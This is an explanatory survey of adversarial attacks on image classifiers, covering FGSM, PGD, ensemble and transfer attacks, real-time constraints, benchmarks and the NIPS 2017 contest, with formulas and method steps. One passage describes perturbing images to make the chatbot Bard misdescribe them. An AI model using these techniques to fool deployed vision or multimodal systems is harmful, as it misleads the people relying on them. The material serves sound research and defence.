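# Adversarial attacks on several models at once and in real time

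## What an adversarial example is, and what "several models at once" and "in real time" mean

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed a photograph of a panda by adding a pattern too faint for a person to notice. An image classifier (a model that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories) then labelled the picture a gibbon. The classifier had originally given "panda" a probability of 57.7%, and after the change it gave "gibbon" 99.3%, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Li, 2018). The same method works on sound, sensor readings and other data.

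Most early attack methods targeted one model and had no time limit. Guesmi, Khasawneh and colleagues (2022) point out in *ROOM* that the designers of these methods wanted attacks that succeeded with small changes to the input, and treated computing time as secondary. Outside the laboratory, attackers may face several models, or data that keep arriving while they work. "Several models at once" and "in real time" each cover more than one problem, and a method that solves one may not solve the others.

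### The perturbation and its limit

Researchers call the change added to the input the perturbation, and they cap its size at a number written ε (epsilon). Usually the cap applies to each pixel separately, so no pixel may change by more than ε. Pixel brightness in an ordinary digital image ranges from 0 to 255, so an ε of 8/255 lets each pixel become up to eight steps lighter or darker. Other caps limit the overall size of the change or the number of pixels that change. A success rate means little without its ε, because a large enough ε makes any classifier fail. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may shift every pixel by more than half the brightness range can turn any image into a uniform grey one, which no classifier could label correctly.

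Zhang and Li use a toy model with ten inputs to show how small changes to an input can have a large effect. The model multiplies each input by a weight of +1 or −1 and adds up the results. In their example the total is −3, which the model converts into a 4.7% probability for class 1. Shifting each input by 0.5, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, adds 5 to the total. The total is then 2, and the probability of class 1 rises to 88%. A photograph has many thousands of inputs, so each shift can be far smaller and the sum still large. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave enough like this toy model for the same thing to happen to them. This hypothesis has decent evidence behind it, but Zhang and Li wrote that the field had no generally accepted explanation.

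### What the attacker knows, and what the attacker wants

A white-box attacker knows everything about the victim model, including its parameters, the numbers set during training. A black-box attacker works without this complete knowledge. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) further divides black-box attacks by whether the attacker can send the model trial inputs and observe the outputs, or has to build the adversarial example without doing so.

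Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong output, while a targeted attack needs a particular wrong output. With a thousand categories, 999 answers count as success for an untargeted attack but only one does for a targeted attack, so their success rates are not comparable.

For live systems, it also matters whether an attack is digital or physical. In a digital attack, the attacker sets the exact numbers that enter the model, for instance by uploading a file. In a physical attack, the attacker can only place an object in front of a camera or play a sound near a microphone, and distance, angle and lighting alter the result in ways the attacker does not fully control.

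### One step or many: FGSM and PGD

Most attacks in this field build on two white-box methods. Both use the model's loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the input to raise it. To decide how to change each pixel, the attacker uses the gradient, which gives how fast the loss rises or falls as that pixel gets brighter. One backward pass through the network (backpropagation) computes the gradient for all pixels.

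Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original input, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters, L the loss and ∇ₓL the gradient. The sign function keeps only the gradient's direction for each pixel, so every pixel moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the desired wrong label and subtracts the term instead of adding it, which lowers the loss for that label.

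FGSM is exactly optimal when the model is linear. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this on a simple model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. The attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% with an ε of 0.25, on a scale where blank paper is 0 and ink is 1. The loss of a deep network is curved, so a direction that is right at the starting point may be wrong once the pixels have moved the full distance.

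Projected gradient descent, or PGD, deals with the curvature by taking many small steps:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε, and the attack computes a new gradient at each point xₜ. If a pixel has moved more than ε from its original value, the projection Π brings it back within that limit. Kurakin and two co-authors had already proposed the iterated form. Mądry and colleagues made it considerably stronger by starting from a random point within the permitted range, and they ran it repeatedly from different starting points.

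Twenty steps of PGD take longer than one because they need twenty forward and backward passes. Extra processors cannot run the steps in parallel, since each one begins where the last one ended. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues measured how much the additional passes strengthened the attack. They tested a network that classified small colour pictures from a standard collection, CIFAR-10, and had learned to resist attacks through adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples. It classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly. FGSM, which uses one gradient, lowered its accuracy to 56.1%, seven steps of PGD lowered it to 50.0%, and twenty steps lowered it to 45.8%.

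One step is sometimes nearly good enough for an attacker who is short of time, but the same researchers found that networks trained only on FGSM examples with a large ε learned to withstand FGSM and had no resistance to PGD. A defender who tests such a network with FGSM alone gets a badly misleading result. PGD is less suited to attacking several models, because, as Zhang and Li note, examples from iterated attacks are stronger against the model they were built on but tend to carry over poorly to others.

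### Three meanings of "several models at once"

In the simplest case, the attacker has white-box access to a known set of models and wants one perturbation that fools them all. An ensemble attack looks for this perturbation by maximizing a single objective that combines the models' losses.

More often the victims are unknown, and the attacker relies on transfer, meaning that an adversarial example made on one model also fools another. The attacker computes the example on a surrogate, a model they control and use in place of the victim. Kurakin and colleagues put the share of examples that transfer anywhere from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the data. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mądry and colleagues, seven steps of PGD on the victim itself left it with 50.0% accuracy. The same attack computed on an independently trained copy left it with 64.2%. The attack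 had little effect when computed on a copy trained only on unaltered pictures, leaving the victim with 86.0% accuracy.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that adversarial examples transfer between models because a perturbation only has to be large enough and point in broadly the same direction as the victim's gradient, and models trained for the same task tend to end up with similar weights. When a deep network and a much simpler, nearly linear one both misclassified an adversarial example, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For a very different, non-linear type of model, the figure was 54.3%. Similarity to a linear model therefore explains a good part of transfer, though the researchers acknowledge that it does not explain all of it.

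A black-box attacker can improve the odds of success in two ways. With query access, the attacker can train the surrogate on the victim's answers, which makes the two models behave more alike. Without it, the attacker can run an ensemble attack on several surrogates, on the reasoning that an example that fools all of them is more likely to fool the unknown victim too.

Finally, "several models at once" can mean several models inside one system. Some defences put a detector in front of a classifier to reject inputs that show signs of tampering. An attacker who knows about the detector can try to build an input that fools both, and Kurakin and colleagues report that this works. Other systems average the outputs of several models. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this with twelve networks trained on handwritten digits. The averaged output had a 91.1% error rate on FGSM examples aimed at all twelve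 networks and 87.9% on examples aimed at only one, so averaging gave almost no protection in that experiment.

A system that raises an alarm whenever its models disagree is harder to fool. If two models mistake a stop sign for two different things, they still disagree and the alarm goes off. The attacker needs both models to give the same wrong answer, or at least compatible wrong answers, so the attack has to be targeted.

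### Three ways to count success

If an attack fools each of two models on 80% of inputs, it could fool both on anywhere from 60% to 80% of inputs. The share is 80% if the two models fail on exactly the same inputs. It is 60% if the 20% of inputs on which one model withstands the attack are entirely separate from the 20% on which the other does. If the failures are independent, the share is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%.

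This is why it matters which success rate researchers report. They most often report the average over the models. The rate on the most resistant model is a stricter measure. All-at-once success, the share of inputs that fool every model in the set, is stricter still, because it can never exceed the rate on the most resistant model and can be far below it.

Two experiments are reported in enough detail to compare all three. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, attacked four classifiers of handwritten digits with ε at 0.2. Bui, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization*, attacked four adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 with ε at 8/255. The figures below are for the plain version of each attack, which gives every model equal weight. The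 last column is the product of the four success rates.

| Experiment | Average over four models | Most resistant model | All four at once | All four, if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, digits | 80.7% | 58.9% | 48.2% | 37.8% |
| Bui and colleagues, colour pictures | 48.3% | 47.0% | 28.2% | 5.5% |

The average misleads for a different reason in each row. In the digit experiment, it combines two models that the attack fooled about 99% of the time with two that it fooled far less often. In the colour-picture experiment, the four models were about equally hard to fool, so the average and the minimum are nearly equal, yet only 28.2% of the pictures fooled all four.

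That 28.2% is also about five times the rate expected if the models failed independently. The models fail largely on the same pictures, some of which they probably get wrong even without an attack. This overlap is a concern for anyone relying on a second and third model to catch what the first one misses.

The right measure of success depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who sends one altered image to many separate services gains a little from each service it fools, so the average success rate across models is a good measure. If the target is a single system whose models must all agree, the image has to fool every model at once, and only the rate at which it does so matters.

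### Three demands in "real time"

Speed can mean throughput, the number of inputs an attack can process per second. It can also mean delay, the time from seeing an input to delivering the changed version. An attack can have high throughput and still have a long delay. For example, an attack that needs 100 milliseconds per image and runs on ten processors at once can handle 100 images a second, more than enough for a camera that takes 30. But each perturbation is ready 100 milliseconds after its frame appeared, and by then the camera has taken three more frames. Researchers often report speed in frames per second, which is a throughput figure. Delay can be calculated from it only if the attack handles one frame at a time.

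Faster hardware helps with both of those, but not with the other difficulty, which is having to act before the rest of the input exists. The victim processes streaming inputs, such as speech, video, sensor readings and market prices, as they arrive, so an attacker can alter only what has not yet arrived. The attacker lacks information about that part and has to forecast it. Guesmi and colleagues describe an attacker who hears the start of a command to a voice assistant, predicts the rest, and computes a perturbation for words the speaker has not yet said.

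### Offline and online time

Guesmi and colleagues divide an attacker's computing time into offline time, before the victim's input becomes available, and online time, after it does. The attacker can spend days on offline computation unobserved.

At one extreme, an attack does all its computation online and without limit, as PGD does when the attacker can use any number of steps and restarts. Such an attack fits the perturbation to the individual input, but it is useless against a live stream if it finishes too late. At the other extreme is the universal perturbation, one fixed change, computed in advance, that works on many inputs. It needs no online computation and does not depend on knowing how the input will continue, so none of the three demands of real time constrains it.

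A universal perturbation succeeds less often than one made for a single picture. Wang and colleagues measured how quickly a perturbation weakens as more pictures share it. On CIFAR-10, with a GoogLeNet classifier, equal-weight perturbations that each served two pictures fooled the model on 85.0% of pictures. When ten pictures shared each perturbation, the rate dropped to 59.0%, and all ten fooled the model in only 0.4% of the groups. Even these figures overstate how well the method would work live, because the researchers computed each perturbation from the same pictures they tested it on, while a universal perturbation for live use has to work on inputs that nobody has seen yet.

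Attacks can split their computation between offline and online work in many ways. FGSM needs a single gradient online. An attacker can also train a small network offline to produce perturbations. Kurakin and colleagues note that such a generator could in theory be even faster than FGSM, since it doesn't have to backpropagate through the victim model. Guesmi and colleagues compute a rough pattern offline and only adapt it to the input online. A black-box attacker can also train a surrogate offline and still act quickly when the input arrives.

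## One image against several image classifiers

Early studies of transfer mostly used small pictures with few categories, such as handwritten digits. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) studied transfer on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, using large networks that anyone could download. They found it fairly easy to make an image that several of these networks get wrong. It was much harder to make the networks all give the same wrong answer, chosen by the attacker. An attack computed on one surrogate almost never achieved this, so they used an ensemble attack.

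### The ensemble objective

Suppose the attacker controls k surrogate models and wants all of them to give a picture x the wrong label y\*. Let pᵢ(y\* | x′) be the probability that model i gives to that label for the altered picture x′. The ensemble attack looks for the x′ that minimizes

−log( α₁p₁(y\* | x′) + … + αₖpₖ(y\* | x′) ) + λ · d(x, x′)

The weights αᵢ add up to one, and Liu and colleagues made them equal. The first term shrinks as the average probability of the target label grows. The second term, weighted by λ, penalizes the distance d between the altered picture and the original. An untargeted attack uses the same average but lowers the probability of the correct label.

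In their experiments, the researchers set λ to zero and controlled the size of the change through the step length. They started from the original picture and ran 100 rounds. In each round, they computed an update for each surrogate and summed them.

The average probability can be high even when one model does not predict the target label. If three of four surrogates give the target label a probability of 1 and the fourth gives it 0, the average is 0.75 and the first term is 0.29, close to its minimum of zero. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the search does not directly push each model to the target label.

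### Two classifiers worked by hand

A small example shows the drawback of averaging. An input consists of two numbers, and two linear classifiers both label it correctly with a margin of 1, so the attacker has to lower each classifier's score by 1 to fool it. Changing the input by (a, b) lowers the first margin by a + 2b and the second by 2a − b, so the gradients are (1, 2) and (2, −1). Both a and b must stay between −ε and ε.

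A small change can fool either classifier alone. The change (ε, ε) lowers the first margin by 3ε, and (ε, −ε) lowers the second by 3ε, so ε = 1/3 is enough in both cases. But the two attacks change the second number in opposite directions.

If each loss is the negative of the margin, averaging the two losses gives the gradient (1.5, 0.5). Both entries are positive, so the sign step is (ε, ε). It lowers the first margin by 3ε but the second by only ε, so fooling both classifiers requires ε = 1. The best joint change is (ε, ε/3), which lowers both margins by 5ε/3 and fools both classifiers at ε = 0.6. Increasing the second entry would lower the first margin more and the second margin less, and decreasing it would do the reverse.

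At ε = 0.6, the averaging attack lowers the two classifiers' margins by 1.8 and 0.6, an average of 1.2. The best joint change lowers each margin by exactly 1. The averaging attack produces the larger average drop but fools only the first classifier, while the joint change fools both. The extra 0.8 drop in the first classifier's margin is wasted. An attacker who needs every model to fail should therefore maximize the smallest drop by concentrating on whichever model is currently most resistant.

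The size of the perturbation a joint attack needs depends on how closely the classifiers' gradients agree. A standard measure of agreement is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. In each row below, the first classifier has gradient (1, 2), and attacking either classifier alone would require ε = 1/3.

| Gradient of the second classifier | Cosine with (1, 2) | ε needed to fool both |
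|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | 0.33 |
| (2, 1) | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| (2, −1) | 0 | 0.6 |
| (1, −2) | −0.6 | 1 |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | impossible |

The second row needs no larger ε than the first because ε caps the change to each number separately, and the two gradients have the same signs. With many pixels, an attacker can fool several classifiers at once even if their gradients are unrelated. If five linear classifiers have gradients of the same size at every pixel but with random signs, the attacker can move each pixel in the direction that lowers most of the five margins. Every margin then falls by about 37.5% of what an attack on that classifier alone would achieve, so fooling all five takes an ε about 2.7 times as large. This only works for models whose gradients the attacker can compute. The same change would on average have no effect on the margin of a sixth classifier with an unrelated gradient,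 so transfer needs some further explanation.

### Four surrogates and one unknown victim

Liu and colleagues used five networks: ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, which share one design at three depths, plus VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They chose 100 photographs that all five classified correctly, so that ordinary mistakes would not inflate the results. For targeted attacks, they hand-picked a wrong label for each photograph that was far in meaning from the right one. They treated each network in turn as the unknown victim and computed the attack on the other four.

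The table gives the share of images that fooled the victim. The single-surrogate columns give the range across the four networks that could serve as the surrogate.

| Victim | Untargeted, one surrogate | Untargeted, four surrogates | Targeted, one surrogate | Targeted, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 61–81% | 100% | 1–4% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 62–87% | 99% | 1–2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 66–83% | 98% | 0–3% | 46% |
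| VGG-16 | 79–81% | 94% | 1–2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 82–95% | 95% | 1% | 11% |

These attacks had no fixed ε. The researchers measured each change by its root mean square over all pixels, in brightness steps. An ε of 16/255 would keep that figure at or below 16. The untargeted changes measured about 17 with four surrogates and 23 with one, so the ensemble did better even with smaller changes. The targeted changes measured about 30 with the ensemble and 23 with one surrogate, which could have given the ensemble an unfair advantage. The researchers therefore repeated the one-surrogate attack at about 31. The victims still gave the target label for no more than 5% of images, so the gain comes from the additional surrogates.

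In the untargeted attacks, all four surrogates misclassified every image, so the share of images that fooled all five networks equals the share that fooled the victim, 94% to 100%. In the targeted attacks, the victim gave the target label for 11% to 46% of images, depending on the victim. This is only an upper limit on the share that fooled all five, because the surrogates gave the target label for just 63% to 99% of images.

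Untargeted images sometimes make networks agree on a wrong label by accident. Liu and colleagues generated such images using VGG-16 and found that when two networks both misclassified an image, they gave the same wrong label in 13% to 40% of cases. That rate is high given 999 possible wrong labels, but an alarm triggered by disagreement between two networks would still catch most of these images.

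These changes were large. When the researchers used smaller changes, with a root mean square between 1.2 and 1.6, images made on one network still fooled that network every time, but the other networks classified 84% to 100% of them correctly. Random noise with a root mean square of 23.6 left the five networks 67% to 86% accurate, so the size of the changes alone doesn't explain the failures.

The results most relevant to an attacker short of time are for attacks that compute only one gradient per surrogate. With four surrogates, a single untargeted step along the gradient fooled the held-out network on 77% to 81% of images. A targeted step produced the target label only about 1% of the time, even on the surrogates. Liu and colleagues attribute the low targeted rate to the small number of labels within reach. They mapped a flat slice of the space of possible images around one photograph,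 and no network gave more than 21 of the thousand labels anywhere in it. A single step moves along one line, which will rarely pass through the region of a particular label.

### A commercial classifier

Liu and colleagues then sent their images to Clarifai, a company that sold image classification online. They did not know its model or training data, and its labels differed from ImageNet's. They did not query the service to train a surrogate. Clarifai's service misclassified most of the untargeted images.

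Of the 100 targeted images made on VGG-16, 57% led Clarifai to return labels unrelated to the picture, and 2% led it to return labels close to the target. For the 100 images made on an ensemble, the figures were 76% and 18%. One of the ensemble images was a photograph of rosehips with "stupa", a Buddhist monument, as its target, and Clarifai returned "Buddha", "gold" and "temple". These percentages depend on a subjective judgement of whether two labels are close. The ensemble images also had larger changes, about 31 against 24, and the researchers did not test Clarifai on the single-model images with larger changes that they had used as a check elsewhere. Larger changes had helped little in that check, so the rise from 2% to 18% is probably due to the ensemble, but the rise from 57% to 76% may be partly due to the larger changes.

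### Why the same image fools different models

Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their five ImageNet networks were nearly perpendicular to one another, with average cosines between 0.01 and 0.04. They concluded that, for ImageNet networks, similar gradient directions do not explain why one image can fool several models. Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed that explanation based on small networks.

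That conclusion may be a little too strong. In a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, a usual input size for such networks, two random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.003, so the measured values are small but well above chance. For a linear model, a cosine of 0.04 means that a change along another model's gradient has to be 25 times as long to have the same effect. Changes of about 1.2 fooled the network they were made on, and single steps of about 23 fooled most of the others, which is a similar ratio. This is only a rough check because loss surfaces curve over such distances, but weak alignment could partly explain why large perturbations transfer.

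Liu and colleagues pointed instead to the boundaries between labels. In the slice they mapped, all five networks correctly labeled the photograph, an anemone fish, within nearly the same region. As the image moved along VGG-16's gradient, the three ResNets also made the same first mistake, "orange". The similar boundaries describe the shared weakness but not its cause, and the maps cover only one photograph.

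Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that pictures contain faint patterns that people ignore but that help predict the label. On their account, models trained on similar data learn many of the same patterns, so a perturbation that imitates another class's patterns will fool many of them. To test this, the researchers altered each training picture so that a network took it for another class, and relabelled it with that class. Nearly every picture in the new set looked mislabelled to a person. Another network trained on this set from scratch still classified unaltered test pictures far better than chance, so the perturbations must have contained useful information about the classes. The researchers also found that architectures that learned more from such a set tended to be fooled more often by adversarial examples made for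 a different network.

This is the most convincing explanation, because the experiment could easily have failed. It also makes the Clarifai result less surprising, since patterns that predict labels in one collection of photographs should be useful in another. It explains less well why targeted examples made on one surrogate transfer badly. Perhaps each network also has its own quirks, and an attack with only one surrogate exploits those along with the shared patterns.

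If perturbations contain real information about a class, people might respond to them too. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They computed perturbations against an ensemble of image classifiers, with an added stage that imitated the early processing of the human eye. Participants saw each picture for less than a tenth of a second and had to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. They made more mistakes when the perturbation pointed to the wrong class than when the researchers added the same perturbation upside down. This control was needed because any disturbance of that size could make a picture harder to recognize. When the picture belonged to neither class, the perturbation shifted people's choices towards the class it was aimed at. The effect was modest, and the study is not evidence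 that people with time to look would make the same mistakes.

Another explanation is that a many-step search for the perturbation fits the surrogate too closely, much as a model can memorize its training data. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Neighbourhood Gradient Information*, argue that gradients computed near the original picture transfer better than later ones. They ran extra rounds near the original picture before the main attack and carried the accumulated gradient into it. One extra round raised success on other models considerably, and the benefit levelled off after about five. Because extra rounds also add gradients, the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of where the gradients were computed from the effect of how many there were.

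### The Common Weakness Attack

A related idea is that an adversarial example transfers better from a flat region of the loss surface. If the victim's loss surface is a slightly shifted version of the surrogate's, an example on a narrow peak will miss the victim's peak, while one on a broad plateau will probably still be on the plateau. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) bases an ensemble attack on this idea.

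They reverse the sign of the loss, so the attacker is looking for low ground. For each model i, let zᵢ be the nearest point at which that model's loss reaches a minimum. Near zᵢ the loss is roughly bowl-shaped, and an example at x lies above the bottom by half of (x − zᵢ)ᵀHᵢ(x − zᵢ), where the matrix Hᵢ describes how sharply the loss curves. Averaged over models, this quantity obeys

E[ (x − zᵢ)ᵀHᵢ(x − zᵢ) ] ≤ E[ ‖Hᵢ‖ ] · E[ ‖x − zᵢ‖² ]

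The attacker can therefore improve transfer by finding a place where the curvature is low and the models' minima lie close together. Chen and colleagues call such a place a common weakness. The distance to the minima is hard to compute, so they derive a further bound that shrinks as the surrogates' gradients agree more.

The mathematics gives a reason to try the attack but does not prove that it works. The bound assumes that curvature and distance are uncorrelated across models. The constant in the second bound also grows as curvature falls, so flattening the loss weakens the guarantee that gradient agreement is supposed to give.

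Each round of the attack has three steps:

1. It computes the gradient for the averaged outputs of all surrogates and moves the image a short way in the wrong direction, to a nearby point where the attack does worse. An example that can recover from there is likely to end up in a flat region.
2. From that point it takes a small step against each surrogate in turn, always starting where the last step ended. Taking the steps one after another favours directions on which the surrogates' gradients agree.
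3. It adds the total movement to a running average of earlier rounds, a technique called momentum, and takes the real step in the resulting direction.

Each round takes about twice as much computation as a round of the plain momentum attack. Chen and colleagues report that five rounds still beat the other methods in their comparison, however many rounds those methods ran.

The tests used 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures, with ε at 16/255. The surrogates were four ordinary ResNets and two adversarially trained networks, and the victims were 31 other models. Against the strongest defended models, the attack beat momentum with plain averaging by about 30 percentage points. Combined with a method that randomly alters the image's frequencies before computing each gradient, it fooled most ordinary networks on more than 99% of images. It also reached 97.5% against DiffPure, a defence that uses an image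 generator to clean pictures before classifying them.

Seeking flat regions helped whether or not any surrogate resembled the victim, while seeking agreement among the surrogates helped most when one did. Several of the adversarially trained victims were larger versions or close relatives of the two adversarially trained surrogates, and Chen and colleagues credit this resemblance for the large gains on those victims. Plain averaging had let the four ordinary ResNets outweigh the surrogate most like the victim.

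The method also worked for object detectors, which find and label objects in a scene. The researchers used two detectors to compute one fixed patch and pasted it into test pictures. They measured mean average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. On the six detectors not used to make the patch, the average score was 12.4, compared with 37.4 for a patch made by averaging the two losses. The patch is a universal perturbation, so it needs no computation during an attack.

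In their final test, Chen and colleagues attacked Bard, the Google chatbot later renamed Gemini, which could describe pictures. They used three publicly available image encoders, which turn a picture into a list of numbers for another model to use. The attack altered each picture to move its list as far as possible from the original's. On 100 pictures at ε = 16/255, the researchers counted 12 misdescriptions, 27 cases of "blindness" and 4 refusals. At 32/255 the counts were 28, 38 and 4, compared with 20, 36 and 1 for the frequency method alone.

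Any success against Bard is notable, because it shared neither task nor output format with the surrogates. But the attack was untargeted, and at the smaller ε Bard gave false descriptions, the failure most useful to an attacker, for only 12 of 100 pictures. At the larger ε, the attack caused 8 more false descriptions than the simpler method, a small difference for 100 pictures. Researchers have since pursued more specific aims in attacks on later commercial models.

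### Which gains survive a common test

Papers on transfer tend to use different surrogates, victims and rival methods, which makes their success rates hard to compare. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than a hundred attacks and ran them under the same conditions, with 1,000 pictures, an ε of 16/255 and, for untargeted attacks, ten rounds. The victims were four convolutional networks, four networks based wholly or partly on the transformer, and five defences. Convolutional networks combine information from small neighbouring areas of a picture, while transformers can relate distant parts directly.

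The ensemble attacks used the four convolutional networks as surrogates. The benchmark's overall averages include these surrogates, which nearly every method fools almost every time, so the figures below are averages over only the other nine victim models.

| Ensemble attack | Four transformer-based networks | Five defences |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 54% | 50% |
| Common Weakness Attack | 40% | 46% |
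| SVRE (reduces differences between the models' gradients) | 54% | 49% |
| AdaEA (adjusts the models' weights) | 54% | 51% |
| SMER (learns the models' weights) | 55% | 49% |
| More Bayesian Attack (samples many variants of a network) | 71% | 57% |

In the 2026 test, the Common Weakness Attack did worse than the plain averaging it was meant to improve on, most likely because of the choice of surrogates. The 2023 surrogates included two adversarially trained networks, one of them a transformer, and many victims closely resembled one of the surrogates. In 2026, no transformer-based victim did. Differences in settings may also have contributed. Either way, the large gains of 2023 do not carry over to every set of surrogates.

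Wang, Ge and colleagues nonetheless conclude that equal weights are inferior, and cite SVRE, AdaEA, SMER and the Common Weakness Attack as methods that do better, but their own results don't support this. By their overall averages, three of the four score below equal weighting, and AdaEA scores 0.3 points above it. Only the More Bayesian Attack clearly improves on equal weighting, by attacking many more variants of a network.

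The benchmark gives the flatness explanation mixed support. Among attacks that only change how the gradient is computed, with ResNet-50 as the one surrogate, the best two both search for flat regions. They average 77.5% and 70.6% over all 13 models, against 38.3% for plain momentum. But a third method that searches for flat regions averages only 43.6%, and the best two also use gradients from many points around the image, which could help by itself. The benchmark also supports explanations based on the data. One method retrains the surrogate so that its gradients follow the distribution of real images in each class. It averages 86.4%, and its 70.8% against an adversarially trained network is the highest in the benchmark. One would expect this result if transfer depends on patterns that really do predict the label.

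Transfer depends heavily on architecture. Images made on ResNet-50 with plain momentum fooled the other convolutional networks 37% to 58% of the time, but the transformer-based ones only 14% to 28% of the time. The original vision transformer, ViT, was the hardest to fool. Ten plain gradient steps transferred less well than a single FGSM step to all seven networks, so an attacker with time for only one step is at a disadvantage only if they have a better iterative method.

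Better methods have largely closed this gap for undefended networks. The strongest, OPS, computes gradients under many random alterations of the image. With ResNet-50 as its only surrogate, it fooled ViT on 90.6% of pictures and each of the other seven undefended networks on at least 95%. The eight individual rates imply that between 75% and 91% of the pictures fooled all eight networks at once. Plain averaging over four surrogates fooled ViT on only 32% of pictures, so it cannot have fooled all eight on more than that. Varying the picture has thus helped more than adding models, although Wang, Ge and colleagues warn against comparing kinds of attack directly, because the methods can be combined and many recent ones need far more computation.

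Defences still help. OPS reached 60.9% against the adversarially trained network, but even the weakest attacks reached about 40%, so the network would probably make many of those errors without any attack. Training on attacks transferred from other models also builds resistance.

Targeted attacks remain much harder. Plain averaging over four convolutional surrogates for 300 rounds produced the target label on less than 1% of images for every transformer-based network. Liu and colleagues reached 11% to 46%, but with changes nearly twice as large as this ε allows and only against convolutional networks. L2T, which learns which alterations of the image to use, had the best result on undefended networks. With ResNet-50 as its only surrogate, it reached 41.5% on ViT and between 75% and 94% on the other transformer-based networks, but less than 3% on four of the five defences. The benchmark also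 lists OPS at 36% to 70% on the defences and only 13% to 34% on undefended networks other than its surrogate. It would be strange for defended networks to be easier to fool, so those figures need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

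## One program against more than a hundred unknown defences: the NIPS 2017 contest

Researchers who test transfer usually choose the victim models themselves. In 2017 the research group Google Brain ran a contest in which independent teams built the attacks and the defences. It was part of NIPS, the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. Kurakin and colleagues published the rules, the scores and the leading teams' descriptions of their methods.

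### Rules and scoring

Teams could enter an untargeted attack, a targeted attack or a defence. They submitted programs, and the organizers ran every attack, then ran every defence on the resulting pictures. Attack programs could not query the defences. In a separate contest the following year, the rules in AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)* allowed up to 1,000 queries per picture.

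The teams had 1,000 pictures to practise on, but the final scores came from 5,000 secret ones. For each batch of 100 pictures, the organizers drew the limit on changes, ε, at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 out of 255, told the attack program the value, and cut back any larger change. According to *CAAD 2018* (Sharma, Le and Alzantot, 2018), the program ran on a machine with one Tesla K80 graphics processor and had 500 seconds per batch including start-up, or five seconds per picture.

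The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. The score of an untargeted attack a was

score(a) = (1 / (|D| · N)) · Σ_d Σₖ [ d(a(Iₖ)) ≠ yₖ ]

Here D is the set of defences, N the number of pictures, Iₖ a picture and yₖ its correct label. The square bracket equals 1 if defence d gives a wrong label and 0 if it doesn't. The score is therefore an average success rate over all pictures and defences. A targeted attack earned a point only when the defence gave the target label, and a defence earned a point for each adversarial picture it labelled correctly. The organizers counted only defences that labelled every picture. The winning attack's 410,363 points and its score of 0.782 imply that there were 105 of these.

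### The winning momentum method

TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University, won all three tracks. Its attack addresses the poor transfer of iterated attacks. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, made the iterated attack transfer better by letting each step depend on all the gradients so far. Each round has three steps:

1. The attack runs the current picture xₜ through every surrogate and averages their logits, the raw class scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. It then computes the gradient of the loss for this average.
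2. It divides the gradient by the sum of its absolute values, because gradients differ greatly in size from round to round, and adds the result to a running total g:

 gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(xₜ, y)‖₁

3. It moves every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of the total:

 xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The total starts at zero, and α is ε divided by the number of rounds, so no pixel can move further than ε. The number μ sets how much of the old total is kept each round. Setting μ to 0 gives the ordinary iterated attack. TSAIL set it to 1, which adds up all the gradients.

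If a pixel's gradients over four rounds are 3, −1, 2 and −1, the ordinary attack moves it up, down, up and down, back to where it started. The momentum attack uses the running totals, which are 3, 2, 4 and 3. These are all positive, so it moves the pixel up four times and uses the whole of ε. Dong and colleagues found that momentum made successive steps more alike. They argue that this helps the attack get past weak spots peculiar to one surrogate, but they also note that steadier steps produce a larger overall change, which could help by itself.

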